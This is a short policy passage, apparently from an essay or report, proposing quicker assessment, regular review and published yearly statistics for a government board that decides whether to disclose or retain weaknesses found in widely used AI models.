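The timetable should be much shorter. For a weakness in a widely used model, the board should have a first assessment within two days, even if the final decision takes longer. It should review any weakness it retains at least every three months, and whenever the developer releases a new version, because the intelligence value or the danger to the public may have changed.

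The government should publish how many findings agencies submitted, disclosed and retained each year, and how long they had held the retained ones. If there were so few cases that even these totals seemed too revealing, it could combine several years or give ranges. An inspector with a security clearance and no stake in the decisions should check the full record.
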